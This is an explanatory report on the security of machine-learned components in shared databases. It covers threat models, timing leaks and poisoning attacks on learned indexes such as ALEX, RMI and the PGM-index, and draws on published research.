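# The security of machine-learned components in systems shared by users who do not trust each other

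## Learned components and where they run

A learned component is a part of a computer system whose behaviour comes from a model fitted to data or past workload, and not only from rules a programmer fixed in advance. Some databases use models to predict where a record is stored or how long a query will run, and processors use small predictors to guess which branch a program will take next. Most learned components do a job that an older mechanism did by fixed rules. This non-learned counterpart is the natural baseline for judging how much speed and risk the model adds.

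Many of these systems serve users who have no reason to trust one another, such as the customers of a cloud database. Access control determines which rows each user may read or change, but a model fitted to all users' rows or queries operates at a layer below that control. *Learned Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes two possible harms: one user may be able to slow the system down for the others, or to learn something about their data without reading it. How seriously to take either harm depends largely on what the component does and whose data it was fitted to.

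### How a learned index finds a key

An index lets a database find a record without reading the whole table. The usual kind is the B-tree. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) uses the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39 as an illustration. If these keys are in sorted order in slots 1 to 7, and each page of a B-tree has room for three keys, the top page holds 17 and 32. The first leaf page below it holds 1 and 15, the second holds 17 and 21, and the third holds 32, 37 and 39. To find 37, the database compares it with 17 and 32, follows the right-hand pointer because 37 is larger than 32, and searches the third leaf.

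Larger tables need more levels, though not many. *The Case for Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 100 million records and pages of 100 keys. The top page narrows the search to a million records, the next page narrows it to 10,000, and two more pages find the record. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of the number of keys, regardless of their values.

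The same paper introduced the learned index. An index takes a key and returns a position, and a fitted function can do that too. An ordinary least-squares line through the seven keys and their slots comes out at roughly

position ≈ 0.154 × key + 0.43

For key 37 this gives 6.13, which rounds to 6, the correct slot. For key 15 it gives 2.74, which rounds to slot 3, where 17 sits. 17 is too large, so the search moves one slot to the left and finds 15. The line predicts the correct slot for five of the seven keys and is off by one for the other two, 15 and 39. The search also works for keys that are not in the table. For 20 the line gives slot 4, which holds 21, and slot 3 holds 17, so 20 is absent. Because the array is sorted, a local search can correct any wrong prediction, and the lookup returns the right answer even if the line fits badly.

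In general, the line approximates the cumulative distribution function of the keys, F, where F(key) is the share of stored keys less than or equal to that key. In a table of N keys, the position is p = F(key) × N. For key 21, the position is 4/7 × 7 = 4.

The advantage of a learned index is easiest to see when the keys are regular. Kraska and colleagues imagine a million consecutive keys starting at 1,000,000, so that key 1,000,009 is at position 10. One multiplication and one addition then find any key, so the index needs to store only two numbers, whereas a B-tree would store a hierarchy of keys. Real data are less regular. When the same team fitted a single small neural network to 200 million timestamps from web-server logs, a prediction took about 80,000 nanoseconds, compared with about 300 for a B-tree. Much of that time was overhead from the machine-learning software, but a single model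 also had trouble narrowing the search from a few thousand records to the right one. The team therefore built a hierarchy of small models in which each model's output selects the next, more specialised model. For workloads that only read data, they reported lookups up to 70% faster than well-tuned B-trees, with an order of magnitude less memory.

Later designs also handle insertions, and two of them, ALEX and the PGM-index, recur in the security literature. ALEX is a tree with a linear model at each node. *Micro-architectural Analysis of a Learned Index* (2021) describes a lookup in which the models lead from the root to a leaf, the leaf's model predicts the key's slot, and an exponential search (one slot away, then two, then four, and so on) corrects a wrong prediction. The PGM-index covers the keys with a chain of straight segments. Its construction extends each segment until a prediction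 would exceed a set error, then starts a new one, so the index is smaller when the data need fewer segments.

### Training, inference and learning from results

Fitting the model is called training, and using it to make a prediction is called inference. For the line above, training happens once, when the database builds the index. The line is out of date as soon as the table changes. For example, inserting the key 20 moves 21, 32, 37 and 39 one slot to the right, and the line's predictions don't account for the shift until someone refits it.

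Systems that face changing workloads therefore retrain. Auto-WLM, the workload manager of Amazon's cloud data warehouse Redshift, predicts how long each incoming query will run and how much memory it will need, and lets short queries go ahead of long ones. *Auto-WLM* (Saxena, Rahman and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system adds every finished query to a sliding window of examples and refits a small set of decision trees to this window at fixed intervals. The system divides the window by running time because most queries finish in under two seconds. Without this division, short queries pushed out the rare long ones, and the model predicted that every query would be short. In online learning, the model updates even more often, while it is serving predictions.

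Learning is harder when the system must choose between options and can measure only the option it took. A database's query optimiser decides how to compute an answer, for instance in which order to combine tables. Many plans give the same answer but take very different amounts of time. Bao, a research optimiser that Ryan Marcus and colleagues published in 2021, chooses among 48 sets of hints to a conventional optimiser, runs the resulting plan and records its time, but has no measurement of how long the other 47 would have taken. Learning under this limit is called bandit learning, by analogy with a gambler who must play slot machines to find out which pays best. In the contextual version, the learner receives a description of the case and a set of possible actions, picks one, and receives a numerical reward. *Deploying a Steered Query Optimizer in Production at Microsoft* (Zhang, Interlandi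 and colleagues, 2022) describes how the algorithm usually starts by choosing at random, then comes to favour the actions that did well while keeping some chance of trying the others.

### Hard cases for the definition

Much older software also adapts to its data, so the definition has to be tested against it. The B-tree is a difficult case because Kraska and colleagues argue that it is already a model, a regression tree whose error is at most one page. This report does not count it as learned, because the keys that guide a search are some of the stored keys, arranged by fixed balancing rules, and nothing is estimated. Counting it as learned would also leave no baseline for comparison. The B-tree's worst-case guarantee is not enough to exclude it, because the PGM-index also has one and is a fitted model.

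A least-recently-used cache keeps items in fast memory and, when full, discards the one that has gone unused for longest. Its contents depend entirely on past workload, but its rule for discarding items does not, so on a strict reading the cache falls outside the definition. Schuster and colleagues use a broader definition and count caches among the "age-old" systems that learn, arguing that they carry the same risks. The disagreement is partly about wording, but some systems do fall close to the border. *Stage* (Wu, Marcus and colleagues, 2024) describes a cache of past running times for Redshift that predicts a repeated query's time as 0.8 times the average of its earlier runs plus 0.2 times the latest. If the runs average 10 seconds and the latest took 15, the prediction is 11. This is hardly machine learning in the modern sense, but it meets the definition because it is an estimate from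 past workload that guides the system's behavior.

Branch predictors are also learned components. They predict which way a program will branch at a conditional instruction, so that the processor can start work early, and they adjust small counters after each outcome.

Schuster and colleagues reserve the term "learned system" for software that uses predictions only internally, to save time or memory. A learned index, for example, still returns the right record when its prediction is poor, but the user waits longer. Similarly, a query optimiser that chooses a bad plan still produces the right answer. Spam filters and language models are also fitted to data and can be part of a larger system, but the term excludes them because the user sees the prediction itself, as a message in the junk folder or text on the screen.

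This separation matters for security because users of an internal component never see its predictions and can observe only their effects. The separation is imperfect, however. Kraska and colleagues also propose a learned version of the Bloom filter, a compact structure that a database uses to check whether a key might exist. Wrongly ruling out a key would change the result, so the design needs an auxiliary structure to catch such errors. Auto-WLM's predictions also affect more than speed, since they help decide when to start extra machines, and Saxena and colleagues note that these decisions directly affect what customers pay.

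### What runs in production

Operators' papers describe more modest deployments of learned components than other accounts often suggest, and Auto-WLM is the clearest case. According to Saxena and colleagues, it scheduled every query on Redshift by 2023, and they believed it was the first component of its kind in a customer-facing data warehouse. But each customer's cluster trains its own model on its own queries. The engineers had tried models trained across clusters and were surprised to find that these did significantly worse, apparently because a general model learns little about any one customer's data. Local training also avoided some legal difficulty because the data never leave the cluster.

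Stage, a running-time predictor that Wu and colleagues described a year later, does use a model trained across customers. It first looks for the query in a cache of past running times, which succeeds for about 60% of queries. If that fails, it uses a local model trained on the customer's own cluster, which also estimates the uncertainty of its prediction. Only when that prediction is both uncertain and long does Stage use a global model, a neural network trained on queries from many customers' installations and meant for the whole fleet. On roughly 30 million logged queries from 300 heavily used installations, Stage cut average latency by 20%. That figure comes from a simulated replay in which queries' waiting times could change but their running times were assumed to stay the same, so it is good evidence that the design works on real workloads but weaker evidence of how it would perform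 in live service.

Microsoft runs QO-Advisor, a system derived from Bao, in production, although Schuster and colleagues write that it uses Bao. *Steering Query Optimizers* (Negi, Interlandi and colleagues, 2021) adapted Bao's approach to SCOPE, a data-processing system that Microsoft uses internally, and Zhang and colleagues brought the work into production as QO-Advisor. SCOPE's optimiser has 256 rules and hence 2^256 possible settings, far too many to treat as Bao treats its 48. For each recurring type of job, QO-Advisor either switches a single rule on or off, chosen from about ten candidates on average, or changes nothing. Its bandit, unlike Bao's, learns from the optimiser's own cost estimates, because measured times were too noisy and took too many resources to collect at that scale. In one test, the times of more than 90% of jobs varied by over 5% between identical runs. Promising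 changes then go through a trial run, and pass only if a second model predicts a reduction of at least 10% in total processing time. QO-Advisor has been on by default for one SCOPE workload since November 2021, and by the time of the 2022 paper it covered several. Because of these differences, findings about Bao need checking before they are applied to QO-Advisor.

The evidence for learned indexes is thinner. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2020) describes adding one to Bigtable, Google's distributed storage system. Searching near a wrong prediction would mean reading whole extra blocks from storage, so the system reverses the usual order by training the model first and then placing each record in the block the model predicts. The prediction is therefore never wrong, but a model that fits poorly produces blocks of uneven size.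 Average latency for single lookups fell by 36% and throughput rose by 55%, mostly because a smaller index means fewer blocks to fetch. Saxena and colleagues cite this as a success on internal workloads, but the paper calls its results preliminary, and they come from five servers holding randomly generated keys.

Elsewhere, learned indexes have been slow to move from research into production. *Updatable Learned Indexes Meet Disk-Resident DBMS* (2023) rebuilt several of them for disk, found ALEX the hardest to convert, and reported that the necessary changes increased storage use. *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* (May 2026) still treated fitting learned indexes into RocksDB, a widely used storage engine, as a research problem. Sato and colleagues do write that high-performance databases and search engines have begun to adopt the PGM-index, but they write as outside researchers,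 not as operators of those systems. For operating systems, Dubeyko's *Machine Learning (ML) library in Linux kernel* (2026) presents a proof-of-concept library.

### What "shared" means

Here, a component is shared when one model is fitted to all users' data and serves all of them. Who those users are varies a lot between systems. In Auto-WLM, they are the users of a single customer's cluster, who may still have quite different privileges. In QO-Advisor, they are teams inside one company. Stage's global model would cover the whole Redshift fleet, tens of thousands of installations belonging to separate customers. Schuster and colleagues point out that even within one database, where permissions can be very fine-grained, all users normally share the same index and query optimiser.

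The seven keys show what this does to an individual user. Suppose that 32 belongs to one user and that another, with no ill intent, adds 33, 34 and 35. The refitted line is now roughly

position ≈ 0.228 × key − 0.53

and it puts key 32 at slot 7, although its true slot is still 5. Before the additions the prediction was exact. The owner of 32 has changed nothing and has read nobody else's rows, yet each lookup of that key now begins two slots away from the record. The B-tree pays for the same three insertions too. With pages this small, the last leaf splits twice, the top page overflows, and the tree gains a level, so that every lookup passes through one more page. But that cost falls on all keys alike, and the number of levels stays within a logarithmic limit wherever the new keys lie.

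## Threat models for a learned component with many users

The user who added 33, 34 and 35 unintentionally slowed down lookups of another user's key, 32. A threat model describes what such a user could do on purpose, given what they control, what they can see and what they want. Schuster and colleagues built one for learned components and posted it as a preprint in December 2022. *Learned-Database Systems Security* (Schuster, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, narrows the claims from learned systems in general to learned components in databases.

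### Where the added risk comes from

Schuster and colleagues trace the added risk to two root causes. One is that a model lets information flow between users in new ways. A system has noninterference when nothing that one user observes depends on another user's secret data or actions, and few shared systems fully meet this standard. A B-tree lookup, for instance, takes longer once other users have stored enough keys to add a level, so its timing reveals roughly how many keys there are but little about their values.

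The fitted line leaks more information. After the neighbour added 33, 34 and 35, the prediction for key 32 was off by two slots. If the neighbour had added 2, 3 and 4 instead, key 32 would have been in slot 8 and the refitted line would have given 8.46, so the prediction would have stayed correct. How long one user waits therefore depends on which keys another user has stored. The neighbour can use this to slow down the owner of 32, and the owner of 32 can use it to learn something about the neighbour's keys.

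The other root cause is weaker worst-case behaviour. Training makes a model accurate on average over the data it has seen, but doesn't limit its errors on data chosen to be difficult. A B-tree's logarithmic limit holds for any set of keys, so an attacker gains little by choosing keys carefully. An algorithmic complexity attack is a sequence of valid operations that drives a data structure to its worst case. The team's poisoning attack on ALEX fits this description, since it made memory use grow exponentially and crashed the index within seconds.

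A system can have one of these weaknesses without the other. The PGM-index has a worst-case limit on lookup time, but lookup times still vary below that limit, and researchers used the variation to learn about other users' keys.

### Who the attackers are

An analyst can search for attacks on a particular system in three steps. The first is to trace whose data and actions reach the model, and whose service depends on its predictions. The second is to ask, for each person with access to some part of that path, which known attacks on machine learning this access would allow. The third is to discard any attack that would work just as well without the model.

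Schuster and colleagues consider five kinds of attack. Concurrent users, who have ordinary accounts on the system, can attempt poisoning, adversarial inputs and timing attacks. Outsiders, who cannot send the component any requests, can attempt tampering and side-channel attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What the attacker sees | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Data or requests that the component will learn from | Their own results and waiting times | A model that later serves others badly, or favours the attacker |
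| Adversarial input | A request to a model already in use | Their own results and waiting times | A costly mistake on that request |
| Timing attack | Their own requests | How long each request takes | Other users' data or past activity |
| Tampering | Conditions on the machine, such as its load, while the component takes measurements | Little or nothing of the component | A model that later serves its users badly |
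| Side-channel attack | Nothing that the component uses | Traces in shared hardware, such as the processor's cache | Users' data or activity |

A user becomes a poisoner by choosing keys 33, 34 and 35 to push the prediction for a competitor's key, 32, off target. The competitor may notice that lookups of 32 have slowed down and infer that somebody now has keys close by. This inference is a timing attack that involves only the competitor's own rows.

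An adversarial input could target a scheduler that, like Auto-WLM, lets short queries go ahead of long ones. The attacker writes a query that the model predicts will take one second but that runs for ten minutes. Queries that really are short have to wait behind it. The attack doesn't change the model, at least until the scheduler next trains on its finished queries. The attacker's query is then one of the training examples, and the model may learn to recognise others like it.

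An attacker might be able to tamper with Stage's predictions of running times without sending anything to the database. Stage's cache gives a query's latest run a weight of 0.2 in the next prediction. In an invented example, a query has run nine times and always taken 10 seconds. Another program on the same machine then competes for memory and stretches the tenth run to 60 seconds. The prediction for the next run rises to 20 seconds, and after one more normal run it is still 14. As a result, the query may wait behind others after the extra load has gone. The attacker would need to run a program on the same hardware.

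A side-channel attacker would usually need to share hardware with the database, but would not need a database account. A process on the same machine could watch which parts of the processor's cache the index uses. The PGM-index needs more segments where the keys are irregular, so the amount of memory it accesses might reveal how irregular the keys are.

*SoK*, a 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, sets out a more general threat model that separates data owners, system builders, users of the service, and outsiders. In a shared learned component, one tenant is often both an owner of training data and a user of the service. This is why Schuster and colleagues consider their attackers realistic, since they need only an ordinary account. Who can get such an account varies by system. An attacker of Auto-WLM would be someone inside the same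 customer's organisation, while any Redshift customer whose queries train Stage's global model could try to influence that model.

The survey also points out that availability, meaning that users can get service when they need it, is hard to define for a model in isolation. For a learned component, lost availability is one of the two main harms, so assessing an attack requires measuring how long other users wait as well as the model's errors.

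### What the attacker cannot do

A user with an ordinary account has little access to the model itself. Papernot and colleagues rank attackers by their access. When the model is in use, the strongest attackers know its architecture and parameters (white-box access), while weaker ones can only submit inputs and observe the outputs (black-box access). During training, an attacker may be able to read the data, insert examples, modify existing ones or even change the learning algorithm. Schuster and colleagues observe that users of a learned component interact with the model only indirectly, through the surrounding system.

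Users do not see the model's predictions. In the learned index ALEX, exponential search doubles its reach at each step, so the time of a lookup reveals the size of the prediction error only to within a factor of about two, and other activity on the machine adds noise. Many black-box attacks need more information than this. Some collect pairs of inputs and outputs and fit a copy of the model to them. Others change an input step by step and keep each change that moves the output in the desired direction.

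Attackers also control the inputs only indirectly. A model that predicts running times may receive only numbers that the database computes from a query, such as how many tables its plan joins, and never the query's text. Attackers usually make adversarial inputs using the model's gradient, which shows how a small change in each number would affect the error. An attacker who finds the best numbers this way still has to write a valid query that produces them, and there may not be one.

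The attacker also cannot set the labels, which are the correct answers paired with the inputs in training. The seven-key index shows how much this can matter. Suppose an attacker could add one false example to the training data, with key 20 in slot 100. The refitted line would be roughly

position ≈ −0.081 × key + 17.8

This line slopes downwards and predicts a slot beyond the end of the array for every stored key. In a real index, however, sorting determines each key's slot. If the attacker inserts 20, it goes into slot 4 and the larger keys each move up by one. The refitted line is then off by at most one slot for any key. An attacker who can only insert keys has to do damage with correctly labelled examples, which generally means using more of them and choosing them more carefully.

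Similarly, Bao's reward depends on how long a plan takes to run, so to make a plan look bad, an attacker has to make it run slowly. In the Stage example, raising the prediction by 10 seconds took 50 seconds of real delay.

For these reasons, standard attacks do not work without changes, but researchers have overcome some of the obstacles. *PACE* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attacks learned cardinality estimators, which predict how many rows part of a query will return so that the optimiser can choose a plan. The estimators it targets learn from past queries and their row counts, and the attacker slips crafted queries into this history. The attacker cannot look inside the estimator (black-box access), so PACE trains a surrogate, a model that imitates it. The surrogate gives the attacker something close to white-box access, and PACE uses it to work out which queries to send.

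How well a surrogate works depends on what the attacker can find out about the target, which may be more than the framework suggests. Many databases have a command, usually called EXPLAIN, that displays the plan for a query and the optimiser's estimated row counts. If a learned estimator supplies those counts, a user with access to the command can see its predictions. The designs of ALEX and the PGM-index are also public, so an attacker can build a copy of either index and test insertions on it before trying them on the real system.

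The handicaps matter less when the attacker does not need fine control. Someone who wants to exhaust an index's memory only has to get the index into any state that uses enough of it, no matter which predictions go wrong. But misleading a model does no harm if a later check catches the error. An attacker who fooled QO-Advisor's bandit, for example, would still have to get past the system's trial runs.

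### Comparison with the non-learned counterpart

Users who share a system can harm one another whether or not it contains a model. For example, one user can slow down a database for everyone else by flooding it with heavy queries. To avoid blaming machine learning for weaknesses that come from sharing, Schuster and colleagues count an attack only if the system's non-learned counterpart does not already allow it.

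Applying the rule to a job scheduler takes some care. In a plain queue that runs jobs in order of arrival, a user can delay everyone by submitting many long jobs, and can estimate how busy the others are from how long a job waits. Both attacks also work on a learned scheduler, but neither counts, because the model did not introduce them. Jobs that finished last week cannot affect the order of today's jobs in the plain queue, because it keeps no record of them. If an attacker's old jobs cause a learned scheduler to misjudge a competitor's new ones, the model has made that attack possible.

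Whether an attack on a learned scheduler counts as new depends on which conventional scheduler is used for comparison. Passing off a ten-minute query as a one-second job would be a new attack compared with a queue that runs jobs in arrival order. Some schedulers, however, put short jobs first without a trained model, using a conventional optimiser's cost estimates. Compared with these, the attack is an old one, since an attacker can also look for queries whose cost the optimiser underestimates. Whether the learned scheduler is easier to fool would still have to be measured.

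A conventional query optimiser chooses how to run a query using statistics about each table, such as the number of rows and the spread of values in a column. A user who can insert rows into a shared table can distort these statistics. A user who times queries may learn something about rows that access control hides, because those rows affect both the statistics and the work the database does. These attacks exist without machine learning, so they do not count against a learned optimiser.

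A learned optimiser such as Bao chooses query plans based on which plans did well for earlier queries, including those of other users. Researchers have shown that it can leak information about those past queries. A conventional optimiser that keeps no memory of past queries cannot leak them this way, so the attack depends on the learned component.

A conventional database can also leak information about past queries, through its cache of recently read pages. A query runs faster if another user has just read the same data, and a patient attacker can exploit this. The model therefore creates a new leak compared with the conventional optimiser alone, but compared with the whole conventional database, it makes a similar existing leak last longer or reveal something different. The cache drops a page when newer ones push it out, while a query can influence the model for as long as it stays in the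 training data.

A whole-database comparison is more useful to a customer deciding whether to switch on a learned component, because it shows how much worse off the customer would be. An engineer who wants to fix the leak learns more by examining the component alone.

### How universal is the threat?

In the preprint, Schuster and colleagues applied the framework to a broad set of learned systems then under development. They found many vulnerabilities and concluded that adversarial machine learning is "a universal threat against learned systems".

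Their survey supports this conclusion if "universal" means that attacks are plausible across a wide range of learned systems. It gives much less support to the claim that most of these systems are dangerous to use. An attack counts as a vulnerability only if it has a route to the model and does not already work against the non-learned counterpart. An attack can meet both conditions and still delay other users very little, or reveal very little about them.

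The team also tested only a few of the vulnerabilities, with two exploits against indexes and one against a query optimiser. The rest of the survey relies on reasoning. The vulnerabilities are not independent pieces of evidence, because many of them depend on the same observation, that a shared model reflects every user's data. If the data's influence on the model turned out to be too weak to exploit in practice, several of these vulnerabilities would pose no practical threat.

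All three exploits worked against prominent research systems and caused different kinds of harm, which is good evidence that the framework can find real vulnerabilities. But the team chose which three to build, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the framework is right. That would require picking claimed vulnerabilities at random, trying to build an attack for each, and reporting the failures too. PACE also demonstrates poisoning through queries alone, though again in a database.

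Schuster and colleagues make a more modest claim in the published version, where they call adversarial machine learning a universal threat to learned components in database systems. They say they applied the framework to components that database researchers are exploring. This claim fits the evidence better because all three exploits concern databases. The preprint offers an argument but no exploit for learned components in operating systems or networks.

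Both versions also state that data leakage is inherent in any system whose learned component several parties share. In a weak sense this is almost true by definition, because a model must be influenced by someone's data to learn anything, and anything that influences its predictions can affect how long other users wait. But how much an attacker can learn depends on how much one key changes those predictions. If a single straight line covered 100 million keys, one more key would barely move it, and no user could detect the change by timing lookups. ALEX and the PGM-index instead fit many small models, each to a group of neighbouring keys. This makes predictions more accurate, but it also means that a new key can change the predictions for nearby keys much more, which is easier for another user to detect.

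## Poisoning an index before it is built

An attacker who can add keys to a shared table before the database builds its index can influence the index's model. Researchers call the attacker's keys "poison keys" and everyone else's keys "legitimate keys." Lookups still return the right records, but they may take longer, and the index may need more memory. Most of this research is on attacks that slow down every user rather than attacks on one chosen victim.

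### How one key moves the others

Fitting a line to a table of m keys means choosing a slope w and an intercept b that make the following quantity as small as possible, where the sum runs over all the keys:

mean squared error = (1/m) × Σ (w × key + b − slot)²

The attacker may add a limited number of keys, and picks them so that even the best line fits badly.

The attacker cannot give a poison key a false slot, because sorting determines its position. *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) is the first study of such attacks on learned indexes, and it shows that sorting also helps the attacker.

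Each inserted key raises the position, or rank, of every larger key by one. In the seven-key table, adding 16 raises the ranks of 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39 but leaves those of 1 and 15 unchanged. Shifting the whole line up would not correct for this, because the two smallest keys have not moved. A false example in ordinary regression adds one bad point, but an inserted key can also change the labels of most of the good points.

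The best line's error equals the variance of the slots times (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between keys and slots. The slots always run from 1 to m, so their variance depends only on the number of keys. Which keys the attacker picks therefore affects the error only by changing the correlation. For the seven keys, the error is 4 × (1 − 0.9536), or about 0.19. Adding the keys 33 and 34 raises it to 6.67 × (1 − 0.9017), or about 0.66, more than three times as much.

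### Choosing the keys

To find the best single poison key, an attacker could try every unused number between the smallest and largest legitimate keys. Numbers outside that range would be easy to filter out as outliers. Kornaropoulos and colleagues noticed that the attacker only needs to try the numbers next to a legitimate key. As a poison key moves across a gap between two legitimate keys, no key changes slot, and in all their tests the error was largest at one end of the gap. In the seven-key table, this leaves 10 candidates out of 32. Their method places several keys greedily, adding the best single key, then the best one for the enlarged table, and so on.

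The greedy method can miss the best combination. Sato and colleagues show this with the seven keys, using a different measure of error that matters for the PGM-index. Instead of the average squared error, the line now minimises its largest error on any key, and the attacker tries to make that largest error as big as possible. Working through some of the choices gives these values:

| Keys added | Largest error of the best line, in slots |
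|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.55 |
| 33 | 0.86 |
| 18 | 0.90 |
| 18 and 19 | 1.25 |
| 33 and 34 | 1.26 |

Adding 2 actually improves the fit. The best single choice is 18, tied with 16, 19 and 20, and an attacker who starts with any of these can reach at most 1.25 with a second key. No pair does better than 33 and 34, although neither is the best choice on its own. Together they push 37 and 39 up to slots 8 and 9 while 32 stays in slot 5. The best line is then roughly

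position ≈ 0.211 × key − 0.47

and it is off by 1.26 slots for keys 1, 32 and 39. It has to climb steeply enough to get near slot 9 at key 39, so it overshoots 32.

The difference here is tiny, but it can be larger in bigger tables. In 9,000 tests on groups of 100 keys, Sato and colleagues compared the greedy method with placing all the poison keys in one consecutive run. The consecutive run was never worse, and it was better in 3,105 tests, by up to 4.4 slots. It is also faster to compute.

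### Attacks on the recursive model index

Real learned indexes use many lines. Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked a two-stage version of the recursive model index (RMI), the hierarchy that Kraska and colleagues proposed. In this version, a neural network chooses among thousands of lines, each fitted to an equal share of the keys. They attacked only the lines and assumed that the network always picks the right one.

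The attacker must then decide how many poison keys to give each line. The method starts with equal shares, then moves one poison key at a time between neighbouring lines, passing a legitimate key the other way so that each line still covers the same number of keys. It stops when the total error no longer rises noticeably. No line may receive more than two or three times the average share, since an overcrowded line might attract attention.

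Poisoning multiplied the mean squared error of a single line fitted to evenly spread random keys by up to 100. The largest increase was 300-fold for the whole RMI and 3,000-fold for one of its lines, both on synthetic keys with a log-normal distribution, which bunches most keys at the low end. The paper's abstract gives 3,000 for the whole index too, but the figure in the experimental results is 300. The index's error rose much less on real data, between 4-fold and 24-fold, when the keys were 5,300 distinct salaries of county employees in Miami or the latitudes of about 303,000 schools.

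These figures measure prediction errors and the distance between the predicted and true positions, not how much lookups slowed down. The team could not time lookups in the original RMI because its optimised code was not public. On the salary data, 10% poisoning tripled the average distance.

### What a wrong prediction costs

How much time a prediction error costs depends on how the index corrects it. Exponential search doubles its reach until it has passed the record, then repeatedly halves the last interval to find it. If the prediction is off by e slots, each phase takes about log2(e) steps, so the whole search takes

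steps ≈ 2 × log2(e)

An error of 4 slots takes about 4 steps to correct and an error of 200 takes about 15, so multiplying the error by 50 adds only about 11 steps.

Mean squared error exaggerates the damage further. A 3,000-fold increase in squared error is roughly a 55-fold increase in the typical distance, which adds about 12 steps. A 300-fold increase adds about 8. A few very bad predictions can also account for most of the squared error while leaving most lookups almost unaffected. An index that checks slots one at a time is more exposed, because a 50-fold increase in error means checking 50 times as many slots.

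Counting steps can also understate the slowdown, because some steps take much longer than others. A processor usually fetches memory in 64-byte blocks, each holding eight 8-byte keys. When the prediction is off by 4 slots, the search may stay within one block. When it is off by 200, the search touches about eleven blocks, spread over a wider area. If those blocks are not already in the processor's cache, the processor has to wait for main memory to supply each one, and each wait can take longer than all the arithmetic. Four times as many steps could then take much more than four times as long. The step count is a better guide to search time for a small table that is entirely in the cache.

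Only timing lookups can show how much this matters. *Testing the Robustness of Learned Index Structures* (2022) applied the attack that raises a line's squared error to several regression models, ALEX and the PGM-index. It varied the share of poison keys from 1% to 20% and compared mean lookup times before and after poisoning. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations suggested ALEX has limited sensitivity to some of these attacks under realistic workloads, and that attacks on an ALEX index already in operation do more damage.

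### The best possible attack on a line

A weak result could also mean that the attack was weak, which was hard to rule out while nobody knew how close the greedy method came to the best attack. In March 2026, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui answered much of that question for a single regression line and squared error in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*.

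They proved that the best single poison key always sits next to a legitimate one. Kornaropoulos and colleagues had inferred this from their belief that the error curve is convex in each gap. The proof relies on the weaker condition that, as the poison key moves across a gap, the error can only rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, so it is always highest at an end of the gap.

They found that the greedy method does not always find the best attack when adding several poison keys, although it had matched an exhaustive search in every earlier test. With the legitimate keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, it adds 12 and then 10, which gives a squared error of 0.56. The best pair, 37 and 38, gives 0.60. They also proved that in any best attack, each poison key is next to a legitimate key or connected to one by a run of consecutive poison keys.

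They calculated an upper bound on the squared error that any attack could cause, to find out how much existing attacks could be improved. The calculation makes the attacker's task easier by allowing the same key to be inserted repeatedly and by requiring the database to fix the slope of its line before the attacker chooses the keys. Across 3,000 tests, the bound was on average 3% above what the greedy method achieved, and never more than 25% above it. The older results therefore do not greatly understate how much poisoning can increase the squared error of a single line.

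The team also timed lookups, using lines fitted to 1,000 keys and exponential search. With 20% poison keys, lookups took up to 1.6 times as long. Adding the same number of randomly chosen keys made almost no difference, so the slowdown came from where the attacker put the keys, not from the larger table. Just 4% poison keys could raise the squared error tenfold, so a 1.6-fold slowdown at 20% fits the logarithmic estimate well. The 1,000 eight-byte keys take up only 8 kilobytes, easily small enough for a modern processor's fastest cache. The experiment therefore measured the time taken by extra search steps but hardly any of the time taken to fetch data from more distant memory.

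### Forcing a PGM-index to use more segments

The PGM-index is built to keep every prediction within ε slots, so making each prediction worse does not work as an attack. An attacker can instead increase the memory the index needs to stay within that limit. The index covers the keys with straight segments, a method called piecewise linear approximation, and uses the fewest segments that satisfy the limit. The lowest level of segments takes up most of the index's memory, so more segments mean a larger index.

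In a September 2026 paper on the PGM-index, Sato and colleagues built an attack called PGM-ATTACK by solving three problems, each of which contains the one before. The first, shown in the table above, is to add a limited number of poison keys to a given set of keys so that the best line's largest error is as big as possible.

The second problem is to make one segment cover as few legitimate keys as possible. A segment ends when the next key would push its error above ε. To end the segment before the hundredth legitimate key, for example, the attacker needs poison keys that push the best line's error on the first hundred above ε, which is the first problem again. In the seven-key table, the largest error before the attack is 0.61, so with ε = 1 one segment covers every key. After the attacker adds 33 and 34, the first segment ends at 34, and the index needs a second one for 37 and 39.

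The third problem is to maximise the number of segments in the whole index. Solving it exactly would take far too long, because each poison key also changes where all the later segments begin. PGM-ATTACK instead works from left to right. For each segment, it tries ten budgets, from no poison keys up to 2ε + 1, and compares how much each shortens the segment with the value of saving those keys for later. The largest budget is 2ε + 1 because that many poison keys beside a segment's first key are usually enough to leave the segment with one legitimate key.

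The team tested the attack on tables of 200 million and 800 million keys, with ε = 128 and one poison key for every ten legitimate ones. The largest increase in the number of segments was by a factor of 120, on YCSB, a set of benchmark keys spread so evenly that 663 segments covered 200 million of them. After poisoning, the index needed 79,800. The number of segments grew by a factor of 1.46 to 6.73 on the other five real datasets and about 24 on three synthetic ones. Adding random keys instead of poison keys doubled the number on YCSB and barely changed it on the other real datasets.

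Most of this variation comes from the index's size before the attack. The attack added about one segment for every 250 poison keys on YCSB, and one for every 170 to 250 on the other datasets. An extra 79,000 segments is a much larger relative increase for an index that began with 663 than for one that began with 256,000. PGM++, a later extension of the PGM-index, grew by more than 35,000 times on YCSB, but only from about 50 bytes to 1.7 megabytes.

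The choice of ε matters for the same reason. On YCSB, the increase was 11.6 times with ε = 16 and 120 times with ε = 128. A larger ε lets each segment cover more keys, which makes the index more compact and gives the attacker more of that compactness to undo.

### How much worse an attack could be

PGM-ATTACK is a heuristic, so a better attack might exist. However, for any ε of at least 1/2, an added key can create at most one extra segment, because the index can always split the affected segment in two. For one table of 800 million keys, this bound allows about 80 million segments, which is far too loose to be useful.

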